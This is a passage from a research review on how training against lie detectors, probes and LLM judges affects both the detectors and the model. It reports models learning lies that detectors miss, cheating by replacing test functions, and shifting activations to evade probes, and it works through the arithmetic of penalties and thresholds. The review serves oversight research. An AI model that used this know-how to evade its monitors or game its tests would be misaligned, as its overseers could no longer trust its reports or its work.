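In one run, the researchers trained against the version of the weaker monitor that saw both reasoning and output. The stronger monitor, which saw the same inputs but was held out of training, fell from a d′ of 3.75 to 1.25 and from an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.810. It still rated the cheats as suspicious, but it now rated honest answers as more suspicious than before. The weaker monitors no longer rated the cheats as suspicious. The probes also could no longer tell the groups apart, because they now gave high scores to everything.

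The fall in AUROC to 0.810 is a large practical loss. If scores are normally distributed and developers choose a threshold that flags 5% of honest answers, the stronger monitor would have caught 98% of cheats before this run and 35% after it. For a policy that cheats nine times out of ten, the chance that an unflagged answer is honest would fall from 86% to 14%. Developers could partly make up for this by averaging scores over many answers, but they would need to know how an honest policy scores. In this run, the scores of honest answers had also moved.

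Aether also estimated how closely the detectors' failures are linked. When the policy lowered the strong monitor's suspicion score for its cheats, the weaker monitor's score tended to fall by at least as much. This suggests that a policy able to evade the strong monitor completely might evade the other detectors too. However, few cheats lowered the strong monitor's score at all, and those that did often lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.9, so this is a long extrapolation.

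Held-out detectors also seemed more likely to suffer evasion than degradation, and new thresholds would often repair a detector that had been evaded. Aether is unsure how much weight this finding deserves. The study covers a few dozen runs of one small model in one environment with an easy way to cheat, and the averages for evasion and degradation include only runs where cheating exceeded 10% at some point. The study is better evidence that held-out detectors can deteriorate than of how often they do or which pairs of detectors are safe to combine.

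Aether therefore advises developers to have experimental or theoretical grounds for thinking that the rest of training does not degrade a detector, rather than assume it still works just because they kept it out of training. MacDermott's calculation needs the same support, because its 90% and 10% figures must hold for the models developers are choosing between, not the ones on which they first measured the test.

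The deterioration was usually gradual, so developers who check a held-out detector several times during a run are more likely to notice it than those who wait until the end. But if they change the training each time the detector gives a bad result, they are selecting on that detector, and they will need another one to judge the final model.

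## Do models become honest or only undetected? Experiments with lie detectors

Aether's experiment mainly measured how training affects detectors. Two studies from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured how training affects the model when the target behaviour is lying. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label the data from which a model learned human preferences. One of their models lied in 8% of its answers. Another lied in 93%, mostly in ways the detector missed. The outcome depended mainly on how many lies the detector caught, how the model learned from the labels, and how strongly training kept the model close to its original state.

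### How the detector affected the labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a form of *preference learning*, in which a model learns from reviewers' choices between pairs of answers. Reviewers who can't check the answers may prefer a confident falsehood to an honest answer. In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the study, Cundy explains that a deceptive model has fewer constraints because it can claim to have solved a problem that it can't solve. Careful checking would expose the lie, but he says that reviewing one record of a coding agent's work in detail could cost thousands of dollars.

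Cundy and Gleave studied a procedure they call SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector), in which careful, expensive reviewers see only the answers that a lie detector flags. Cheap reviewers handle the rest. The researchers expected companies to adopt something like it to save money, and wanted to know when it would fail. They were not recommending it as the best available method.

The DolusChat dataset contains about 65,000 conversations written by leading language models. Each conversation gives an AI assistant several facts, including one it has a reason to hide, followed by a user's question and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a glitch has caused an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, while the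 deceptive one denies that anything happened and mentions that usage is up by 12%.

They trained the detector on 5% of the conversations, kept another 5% for the final evaluation, and used the remaining 90% for preference learning. The detector was a linear probe that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, at the end of each answer. A formula took the place of human reviewers, and gave each answer a reward:

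- 2 for a lie that the detector missed, because the cheap reviewers prefer lies they don't notice.
- 1 for the truth.
- −1 for a lie that the detector flagged, because the expensive reviewers recognise it.

The formula then picked the winner of each pair at random. If R_t is the reward for the truthful answer and R_d the reward for the deceptive one, the truthful answer won with probability

exp(R_t) / (exp(R_t) + exp(R_d))

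An undetected lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beat it 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, but their formula gives 12%, which is also the figure in FAR.AI's later study.)

The detector's score was not part of the reward during reinforcement learning, and the policy received no gradient from it, so the policy could learn about the detector only indirectly, through which answers had won. The probe always read the original model's activations, so a policy could evade it only by changing the text it wrote. But Cundy and Gleave point out that SOLiD does not remove the incentive to lie, because an undetected lie still earns the highest reward.

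### Learning from its own answers or from fixed pairs

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms on the same labels. They first fine-tuned the model on the winning answers and used the result as the reference model for the KL penalty.

The first algorithm, GRPO, compares answers within a group, as in the coding example. Here each group has eight answers to the same question. A *reward model* scores them, using what it learned from the labelled pairs to predict how much reviewers would like each answer. The second algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has no reward model. It adjusts the policy directly to make the winning answer in each pair more likely relative to the losing one. The policy generates no answers during DPO training.

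The researchers varied the detector's threshold between runs, which changed its true positive rate, the share of lies it caught. Another language model, GPT-4o, then classified the trained policy's answers as lies or not. Its labels matched human judgements 91% of the time.

With GRPO, the policy mostly told the truth when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, but lied in more than 85% of its answers when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70 to 75%. With DPO, lying increased only gradually as the detector became weaker, and stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. The table shows three of the policies, each tested on the same 100 questions.

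| Algorithm | Lies caught during labelling | Policy's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in 22% of its answers, typically when, according to the stated facts, outsiders were forcing the assistant to lie, or when the lie was harmless. So the first policy in the table was more honest than the model it came from. DPO's limit of 25% is less impressive because it is close to the original model's rate.

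Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the algorithms to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to the same question from the policy and compares their scores. If one of them is a lie that resembles those the detector missed, the reward model gives it a high score and the update reinforces it. DPO trains the policy on only one lie per question, which the policy did not write, and the only signal is whether that lie was preferred. Each pair has a different question and a different lie, so it is hard to isolate what allowed a lie to pass.

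DPO can still learn how often lies win overall. As the detector's true positive rate rises from 0 to 100%, that rate falls linearly from 73% to 12%. The DPO policies stayed much closer to this line than the GRPO policies did, which suggests that they mostly learned the overall rate rather than how to fool the detector. But algorithms like GRPO generally produce better models than DPO, so developers who choose DPO for its limited exploration may have to accept a less capable model.

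### How the KL penalty kept policies honest

When Cundy and Gleave trained a policy with GRPO against a detector that caught about 70% of lies, lying fell towards zero as they raised β, the strength of the KL penalty. With β below 0.05, around 90% of the policy's answers were undetected lies. β mattered much less with a detector that caught about 91% of lies, and it made no significant difference with DPO.

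The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts this kind of effect. A reward model that had learned the labels perfectly would score an undetected lie one point above the truth. The formula multiplies the odds of that lie, relative to the truth, by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1, the default in these experiments, but only about 7 when β is 0.5.

Cundy and Gleave conclude that the KL penalty, which developers often think of as a way to stop a policy from producing garbled text, was also partly responsible for their policies' honesty. They doubt that penalties as strong as theirs are practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models have been using lower and lower values of β.

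### Did the policies learn which lies would pass?

A simplified calculation helps to interpret the GRPO results. Suppose the policy can't tell which of its lies the detector will catch, and the detector catches a share t of them. A lie then has an expected reward of

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer earns a reward of 1, so lying earns more on average only if the detector catches less than one third of lies. If it catches 70%, a lie earns −0.1 on average. If it catches 57%, a lie earns 0.29. In both cases, a policy that lied without regard to the detector would do better by telling the truth, but the GRPO policies lied in most of their answers. They had probably learned to tell lies that the detector was unusually likely to miss.

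The calculation leaves out the reward model, which scores a GRPO policy's answers. Suppose the reward model can't distinguish caught lies from missed ones either, and learns only how often lies win. It will then score lies above honest answers if lies win more than half of their comparisons, which happens when the detector catches fewer than about 38% of the lies. This threshold is slightly higher than one third, but still far below the detection rates at which the policies began to lie.

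The detector's scores are more direct evidence. Almost every answer from the policy trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many scored much higher than truthful answers did. A lower threshold would therefore still catch many of the lies, but it would also flag more truthful answers.

If the policies learned which lies would get past the detector, the reward model must have contained information about this. Cundy and Gleave checked this with a second reward model that was easier to examine. They trained it on the actual rewards of 2, 1 and −1, whereas the ordinary reward model was trained only on which answers won and lost. The second model recognised truthful answers almost perfectly, whatever the detector's threshold. When the detector caught about 60% of lies, the model correctly identified about 80% of the caught lies and 70% of the missed ones.

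That is enough to make lying worthwhile. Out of 100 lies, the detector would catch 60 and miss 40. The reward model would correctly classify 28 of the missed lies as missed, and would wrongly classify at most 12 of the caught lies as missed. If a policy told only the lies that the reward model classified as missed, the detector would catch at most 30% of them (12 of 40), just below one third.

Two other results support the same conclusion. When the detector caught nearly all lies, the reward model recognised almost none of the few that remained, probably because it had too few examples to learn from. Policies trained with this better-informed reward model also became honest only at a higher true positive rate than policies trained with the ordinary one. An appendix puts these rates at about 75% for the better-informed model and 60% for the ordinary one, although the main text gives 70 to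 75% for the ordinary model.

However, the reward model may not explain everything. As the detector's true positive rate rose from 70% to 88%, the share of missed lies that the second reward model recognised fell from about 55% to 35%, while the policy's rate of lying fell from about 90% to 25%. Cundy and Gleave think the first drop alone is unlikely to have caused the second. Reinforcement learning may also amplify small differences, though they did not test this. It keeps pushing the policy towards whichever kind of answer scores higher, so a modest change in the reward model could reverse the direction of training.

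### Larger models

The first study found no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, extended the study in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) to five Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with up to 32 billion.

Scale could have helped, because lies are easier to detect in the activations of larger models. It could also have hurt, because larger reward models learn more from each example and so might learn the detector's weaknesses from fewer missed lies. The team trained the policies with a variant of GRPO. The same KL penalty coefficient β lets models of different sizes change by different amounts, so the team adjusted β throughout training to keep every policy at about the same KL divergence from its reference model.

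With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter model. The decline was statistically robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. With weaker detectors, it was only marginally significant and depended on the largest model, which was trained only once at each setting. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

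These percentages count every lie that scored below 0.999 on the detector's scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the threshold used in labelling. In the first study, the detector caught only about 80% of lies at a threshold of 0.999. Catching 99% requires a lower threshold, so a detector set to do that might have flagged some of the lies counted in the 14%.

Much of the improvement came from the fact that larger models were already more honest before this training. The smallest models initially deceived users in around 80% of their answers, partly because they invented facts, while the largest did so in fewer than 20%. A rate of 14% is therefore a fairly small improvement for the largest model.

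Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether two factors affected the final rate of undetected deception: how often the reference model already told undetected lies, and how strongly the reward model preferred such lies to the truth. Both did, and their importance did not differ significantly in twelve of fourteen groups of runs. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly than smaller ones did. Scale therefore increased the incentive to deceive, but larger reference models were also more honest, and this had the greater effect. The analysis is observational, and other effects of scale could have influenced both factors. If this analysis is right, the trend offers little reassurance about a large model that starts out dishonest.

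The team also checked whether a new probe, fitted to the trained policy's own activations, would catch more lies than the original probe. The new probe made no meaningful difference at 8 or 70 billion parameters. This goes against Neel Nanda's guess that a new probe will usually work when the old one stayed fixed during training. But it isn't a full test, because the new probe was fitted to the lies in the dataset, not to the kind of lies the policy had learned to tell.

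### Lies that the judge missed

A policy that learns to tell less obvious lies may also evade the judge that researchers use to measure its honesty. The first study's judge had to label each answer either truthful or deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o new instructions to count omitting important details as deception, and allowed it to label an answer ambiguous.

They then applied both sets of instructions to 200 answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a detector that caught about 70% of lies. Under the old instructions, 57.5% of the answers counted as deceptive, compared with 74% under the new ones. A person who didn't know either verdict examined the 33 answers on which the verdicts differed, and agreed with the new verdict on 28. In many of these answers, the policy had played down a problem or changed the subject.

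For the original, untrained model, the two sets of instructions gave much closer deception rates, at 23.5% and 30%. Training had therefore increased the kind of deception that the old judge tended to miss. The new instructions also gave higher deception rates at every true positive rate tested, so the first study probably understated how often even its most honest policies misled people. Deception still fell as the detector caught more lies.

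### Detectors trained on other data

SOLiD is only worth using if it saves expensive reviews. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, developers have 120,000 answers, a tenth of which are lies. They review 3,000 answers to find 300 lies for training a detector. The detector then catches 80% of lies, flags 5% of truthful answers, and sends 15,000 answers for review, bringing the total to 18,000 reviews. If the developers had spread those reviews at random, they would have checked only 15% of the lies. This is well below one third, so the model would still have earned more reward by lying.

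False positives reduce these savings, and they become much more common when the detector's training data differ from the data it has to label. Developers often have no labelled lies for a new task, so they may have to use a detector trained on another task. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this on DolusChat with detectors trained on two other datasets: MASK, which contains about 1,000 situations that pressure a model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts, which contains 612 simple statements, half of them false. The next table, based on their summary on FAR.AI's website, gives the share of truthful answers that each detector flagged when its threshold was set to catch 90% of lies.

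| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

The policies trained with borrowed detectors had about the same rates of undetected deception as before, so the main drawback was the expense of reviews. The team used about 55,000 truthful answers from DolusChat in training. A false positive rate of 1.9% would send about 1,000 of them to reviewers, and a rate of 67% would send about 37,000.

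A detector can also fail on the same questions if a different model writes the answers. DolusChat's answers are short texts by leading language models. At high true positive rates, a detector trained on those texts flagged more than half of the truthful answers written by the 8-billion-parameter model itself. Training the detector on that model's own answers reduced the problem.

To collect lies in the models' own words, the team mostly instructed the models to deceive. The models also gave some deceptive answers without being told to, and the detectors did far worse on those. At its normal threshold, the detector flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. When an uninstructed lie was compared with a truthful answer to the same question, the lie got the higher score 53% to 72% of the time, depending on the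 model and the detector. Guessing would give 50%. Instructed lies got the higher score 90% to 100% of the time.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The uninstructed lies were few and subtle, and several included the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so some may hardly have been lies. Still, developers mainly need a detector for uninstructed lies, and a true positive rate measured mostly on instructed lies may greatly overstate how many uninstructed ones the detector would catch.

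Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had similar difficulty with new kinds of lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, they trained detectors on lies that open-source models had told in their own words. On cases unlike the training data, these detectors barely did better than language models that were only prompted to detect lies, and larger prompted models often did better than the trained detectors.

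### Rejecting flagged answers without a review

A cheaper version of the method, SOLiD-Defer, uses no expensive reviewers once the detector is trained. It gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not the answer is a lie. Cundy and Gleave calculated that this would save 48,600 expensive reviews in a typical case with 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers. Their policies were about as honest as before when the detector caught 80 to 90% of lies. When it caught 95%, however, one policy lied much more often. Cundy and Gleave suspected that the false positives had given the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to.

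The larger study did not find this problem. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, policies trained with either version told undetected lies in roughly 10 to 20% of their answers. The two versions also performed alike with a detector from MASK that flagged about half of truthful answers.

The earlier calculation suggests why so many false positives did so little harm. If the detector flags a share f of truthful answers, the truth now earns 1 − 2f on average, while a lie still earns 2 − 3t. For a policy that can't tell which answers will be flagged, lying pays only if

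t < (1 + 2f) / 3

With f at 50%, the detector has to catch two thirds of lies instead of one third. The borrowed detector caught 99%, so honest answers still earned more reward than lies. With f at 67%, the highest rate for Qwen, the requirement rises to 78%. The Qwen detector caught 90% of lies, which is much closer to the requirement, and a policy that learned to avoid flags could lower that rate to 78%. The team tested SOLiD-Defer with borrowed detectors only on Llama models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn in their summary that it may stop matching the full method when false positives are common.

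### What the experiments leave out

In both studies, the conversation contains everything needed to recognise a lie. This made deception easy to measure, but it also means that a language model reading the text could catch most of the lies without a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such a monitor to outperform probes on this dataset. Probes would be more useful for lies about information that only the model has, which neither study tested.

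The definition of a lie is also broad. An answer could count as deceptive because the model misread the facts or made something up, as the smallest models often did. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argue that a proper test of a lie detector needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They found that many models trained to lie for research don't meet this requirement, so earlier results, both good and bad, are hard to interpret.

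The simulated reviewers followed a fixed rule, and every comparison was between a truth and a lie. Real reviewers disagree, and most of their comparisons would be between two honest answers of different quality. Their labels would probably contain less information about which lies pass, but real reviewers may also have weaknesses that a fixed rule lacks. DolusChat doesn't measure how useful an answer is. The model could always answer truthfully by repeating a fact from the conversation, but in coding tasks it may be unable to find an honest solution.

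Neither study tested reasoning models. Developers could look for signs of deception in such a model's chain of thought as well as in its activations, but Hollinsworth and colleagues expect long reasoning could make deception harder to detect. They also note that preference learning is becoming a smaller part of training, as developers rely more on rewards that a program can check.

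## Penalising or discarding detected cheating in coding tasks

A detector has to counter a stronger incentive to cheat in coding tasks than in the lie-detector studies, because the model may be unable to find an honest solution.

Wong and colleagues studied penalising and discarding detected cheating in their LeetCode environment, where Qwen3-4B can replace the function that grades its code. Their first benchmark, published in December 2025, used three training runs per setting. A larger study, published in November 2026, used ten and changed some of the conclusions.

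Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In the 2025 runs without a countermeasure, it learned to exploit the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, it cheated in about 79% of evaluations, meaning that its code passed only the tests it had written itself. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

### Two ways to use a flag

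When a detector flags an answer, developers can lower its reward (a *penalty*) or leave it out of the update (*screening*). Either way, the training algorithm first samples sixteen answers to a problem and gives each one 0.5 if it compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests. The detector then checks each answer, and the methods diverge:

- With a penalty, the algorithm subtracts 3.0 from each flagged answer, so a detected cheat falls from 3.5 to 0.5. It then compares all sixteen answers with the group's average.
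- With screening, the algorithm discards the flagged answers, averages the rewards of the others, and updates the policy only on those.

Suppose a group contains three honest solutions, nine honest failures and four cheats, and the detector is perfect. With the penalty, the cheats score 0.5, below the group's average of 1.06, so the update makes them less likely. Screening removes the cheats, and the remaining twelve answers average 1.25. The update then favours the honest solutions over the honest failures, but it does not teach the policy to avoid the cheats.

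### Results of the first benchmark

With a perfect detector, which had access to the real tests, the penalty reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, and they could not explain it. They were also surprised that cheating gradually increased under screening, since no cheating solution had contributed to an update.

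They then simulated weaker detectors by reversing the perfect detector's verdict on a random 10% or 30% of answers. The penalty prevented more cheating than screening did, but it also harmed the model's coding more. The algorithm gives one reward to a whole answer, so a penalty for a false alarm discourages everything in that answer, including good code. Across all the detectors, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with a penalty at the same detector accuracy.

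The next detector was a linear probe, fitted to examples of cheating from models that had already learned this loophole or two similar ones. When used as a penalty, it reduced cheating in evaluations to 0%. No run produced more than three cheats during training, out of roughly 51,000 answers. The probe left less cheating than a simulated detector with 90% accuracy, which left an average of 15%, even though the probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training.

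This is partly because only one of the three runs with the simulated detector learned to cheat. Most runs in the benchmark either hardly cheated or ended with cheating rates of 40 to 60%, so an average over three runs depends heavily on luck.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a detector prevents cheating, because it counts misses and false alarms equally. When cheats are rare, a detector that flags all of them and a fifth of everything else is about 80% accurate. The effect of false alarms also depends on which answers the detector flags. The researchers suggested that the probe may have detected precursors of cheating. If it often flagged failed attempts to replace the tests, its false alarms would have discouraged the habit that leads to cheating. The simulated detector, by contrast, was equally likely to flag any honest answer.

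The last detector was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. It classified only about half of answers correctly during training, but it flagged roughly 85 to 95% of the cheats. Penalising flagged answers gave some protection, but the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs that discarded them instead. Both methods noticeably harmed the model's coding.

Across all five detectors, cheating ended above 20% in four of the fifteen screening runs and one of the fifteen penalty runs. This is weak evidence that penalties are more reliable, because if the two methods were equally likely to fail, at least four of the five failures would occur in screening runs about one time in six.

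### When the penalty is too small

In the penalty run that failed, the simulated detector was right 90% of the time. At around step 50, a few cheats escaped detection and briefly raised the average reward for cheating. By about step 100, cheats made up a fifth of all answers. At that point, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, more than the 0.5 an honest failure normally earned, even though the detector caught nine cheats in ten.

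Wong and colleagues calculated an average reward of 1.25 for an honest attempt, well above the 0.8 for cheating, but they assumed that the model solves 35% of its problems. If it solves a problem with probability q, and the detector wrongly flags a tenth of honest answers, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3q − 0.3 on average. This exceeds 0.8 only if q is above 20%, which was roughly the model's average success rate before training. On many individual problems, its success rate was lower. Because the algorithm compares answers to the same problem, it can reinforce cheating on hard problems even when honest attempts earn more reward on average across all problems.

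Chance has a large effect while cheats are still rare. If a batch contains five cheats and the detector misses two, the average reward for the five is 1.7. A detector that catches 90% of cheats would miss at least two of five about 8% of the time, so this would probably happen more than once over dozens of updates.

For a detector with true positive rate t and false positive rate f, a penalty P makes cheating worse than even an honest failure if

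P > 3 / (t − f)

A perfect detector needs a penalty just above 3.0, the 90% detector needs 3.75, and the 70% detector needs 7.5. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4.0 would have lowered the average reward for cheating from 0.8 to −0.10 in the failed run. They also warned that a larger penalty does more damage when applied to an honest answer.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar threshold with a different detector and a larger model, whose instructions invited it to take shortcuts. Without a penalty, 82 to 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. The task reward was 1, and a penalty of λ = 0.5 hardly reduced cheating. With their detector, a penalty of λ = 1 reduced the share of cheats to about 30%, and λ = 2 or 10 reduced it to between 1 and 5%. The stronger penalties also raised the share of attempts that passed the visible tests honestly, from 5–8% to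 27–32%.

The smaller penalty of λ = 1 worked better with more training. Between steps 260 and 360, cheating was 0% in the six runs that continued with their detector. In runs that used another kind of probe at the same λ, about half of the passing solutions were still cheats. The size of the penalty alone therefore doesn't predict the outcome.

### When screening removes too much

Screening can fail when the detector flags too many honest answers. Suppose a group has three honest solutions, ten honest failures and three cheats. If the detector flags two of the cheats and nothing else, the update reinforces the honest solutions and the remaining cheat.

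If the detector also flags ten of the thirteen honest answers at random, there is a 42% chance that all three honest solutions are among them. In that case, only three failures and one cheat remain, and the update reinforces only the cheat. The cheat also has more influence than before, because few other answers are left in the batch.

In one of the 2025 runs, the policy's answers changed into a kind that the judge was bad at assessing, and the judge began screening out nearly all of them. Almost all the remaining answers were undetected cheats. A run with the probe failed in a similar way once screening removed more than half of the answers. When screening removes this many answers, cheating can take over within a few steps, even if the detector's accuracy remains high.

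The researchers saw each of these failures in only one or two runs. The arithmetic shows that a weak penalty or excessive screening can let cheating spread, but the benchmark results are not enough to estimate how often either does.

### Did the policies evade their detectors?

In the runs that learned to cheat, detector accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last ten steps. In the other runs, it fell or rose slightly. One would expect this pattern if the policies had learned to evade their detectors, but the researchers had too few runs to calculate a standard error and did not claim to have proved evasion.

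A detector's accuracy can also fall without any evasion, because the mix of answers changes. Suppose a detector always catches 60% of cheats and flags 5% of other answers. When there are no cheats, it is right 95% of the time. When 46% of answers are cheats, it is right only 79% of the time, although it recognises each kind of answer as well as before. A few failed runs also don't show whether a weakening detector allowed the cheating or the spread of cheating lowered the accuracy.

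To test for evasion more directly, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave the same text to the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores on their activations. The scores should match if training has changed only what the model writes. A lower score for the trained model means that training has changed how the model represents the text.

They found both kinds of change. The policies first learned to cheat in ways that the probe had misclassified from the start. Once cheating was common, the activations also shifted, which lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policies had received the probe's score only as a number in their reward, with no gradient through the probe. These results limit the reassurance from the experiments by Fel and colleagues, in which probes used this way had stayed largely reliable.

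The shift occurred mostly in the layer the probe read and a nearby one. It did not affect probes on more distant layers in the same way, so those probes might still have worked as held-out detectors.

The probe in these runs was worse than the one in the first benchmark because the researchers had fitted it to examples of deception from other tasks. It caught about 51% of cheats and flagged 10% of other answers, while a new language-model judge caught 67% and flagged 3.5%. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat, whichever detector was used to penalise it. By the formula above, the penalty needed to be about 7.2 with the probe and 4.7 with the judge, so the actual penalty of 3.0 was too small for hard problems even if the model did not evade detection.

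However, the simulated 70% detector, which needed a penalty of 7.5, prevented cheating at least as well as the probe and the judge. Its errors were random, so the policy had no pattern to exploit. Wong and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness during training may matter more than its accuracy before training. The first benchmark's surprising result, that a probe outperformed a more accurate simulated detector, therefore doesn't hold for probes in general. In the larger study, a probe fitted to cheats from this environment again suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted by 0.32 in new runs.

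#### More pressure, more side effects

The larger the penalties were relative to the rest of the reward early in training, the less often the model learned to cheat, but the more its activations tended to shift. Screening with a probe caused no shift, though some policies still cheated in ways the probe missed. Screening with a judge had no advantage over a penalty.

The heaviest setting used a penalty proportional to the probe's score, at twice the usual weight. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and submitted useless code or nothing. When the detector flags most answers in a group, an unflagged but worthless answer can score above the group's average.

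In one run, the policy never learned to cheat, but training still made the probe much worse at detecting cheats. The probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. The flags gradually disappeared as the model learned to avoid false alarms. This alone reduced the share of cheats the probe caught in a stored test set from 89% before the run to 48% after it. Anyone who checked only whether the policy cheated would have considered the run a complete success.

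Several judges could also lose accuracy together. In three runs where the policy trained against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. Part of the drop may reflect the changing mix of answers, which would affect all four judges. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although the judges had performed similarly on a fixed set of examples before training.

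Wong and colleagues then combined lower thresholds and easier problems with either screening by the probe or a penalty from a stronger judge, and tested these changes in two other environments. In one, a medical chatbot learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses, and the changes reduced this to the level of a model trained without the incentive to agree. In the other, where the model wrote biographies, the improved judge stopped it from inventing facts, but the improved probe helped only a little.

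### Learning to cheat from honest answers

The result for screening with perfect labels also changed in the larger study, where four of the ten runs learned to cheat even though the detector had removed every cheat from the updates.

The cause was the definition of a cheat, which covered an answer only if it replaced the tests and its code failed the real ones. An answer that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the batch and earned the full reward of 3.5. If a group contains four correct solutions and three of them also replace the tests, screening keeps all four, and the update reinforces replacing the tests along with solving the problem. When the model later replaces the tests on a problem it can't solve, screening discards that answer as a cheat but does nothing to discourage the model from replacing tests.

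Another 2025 experiment produced a similar effect through the model's reasoning. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with a set of tests that included a wrong one, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. When told to make sure it passed, even if that required special-casing, the model cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the resulting dataset by hand. They then trained the model to give these honest answers to the same problems without the instruction that encouraged cheating.

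After training, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind. The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on only cheating answers. When the researchers used the same prompt to collect the honest answers and to train on them, cheating fell, as one would expect.

Although the final code was honest, half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In some, the model considered a special case before deciding against it. Training on these texts taught the model to think about passing the tests without being told to, and on other problems this could lead it to cheat.

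The researchers also considered whether GPT-4o-mini was picking up a hidden trait from text written by a copy of itself, an effect known as subliminal learning. To test this, they trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after ordinary training on honest answers, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

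The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They also deliberately created the mismatch between the two prompts and doubted that this mechanism explains cheating in leading models. One commenter expected that much longer training on honest answers would eventually reduce cheating.

Both experiments show a weakness in filtering by a visible property. Training reinforces the whole answer, although the filter checks only one feature of it. If the answers that pass share a pattern that leads to cheating, the policy can learn that pattern even when the filter makes no mistakes.

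Filtering can still work well if the remaining examples don't carry such a habit. *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study of a small arithmetic coding task, removed every cheat from the example answers used for fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalties during reinforcement learning also preserved the model's real ability, but they required a reliable check for cheating throughout training, whereas the filter needed one only once.

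Developers can also widen the filter to catch failed and unnecessary attempts to cheat, but Jiang and colleagues found that training a detector only on successful cheats is not enough for this. On problems with editable tests, such detectors ranked an attempted shortcut above an ordinary answer to the same problem only 13 to 65% of the time, compared with more than 96% for detectors trained to recognise attempts. Extending the filter to thoughts about cheating is riskier, because it would favour answers whose written reasoning doesn't mention cheating, even if the model still considers it.

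### Cheating that retreats and returns

A fall in cheating may also be temporary. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems with the same rewards of 0.5 and 3.0. The models could rewrite the test function, but nothing in their instructions suggested that they should. In all five runs of each model, cheating followed the same course:

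1. During roughly the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little. They wrote real tests with expected answers, and their own code failed them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. They rarely succeeded.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that reported success whatever the code did. Successful cheating soon dominated.

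A developer who looked only at step 20 might have concluded that the model had given up cheating. The model was cheating less by then because its first form of cheating had failed to earn a reward. It wasn't evading a detector, since this training didn't use one.

Wu and Tang suspected that cheating returned because honest work earned too little reward, and they tested this in two ways. First, they switched from medium and hard problems to easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to cheating. Second, they limited the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. Lower limits made cheating return sooner in both models. This is good evidence that scarce honest rewards make cheating return sooner, because they changed how much honest work could affect training and kept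 the loophole the same.

Wong and colleagues similarly found less cheating on easier problems. Without a detector, the model learned to cheat in every run on the standard problems, which it initially solved 20% of the time. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, it learned to cheat in only 60% of runs, and cheating started about 70 steps later on average. Training twice as long on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the cheating.

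Wu and Tang also suggest that the models learned what a passing answer looks like during the period of honest work, and that this helped them cheat more effectively. Wu and Tang didn't test this. The models may instead have produced, by chance, a test function that always succeeds, which training then reinforced.
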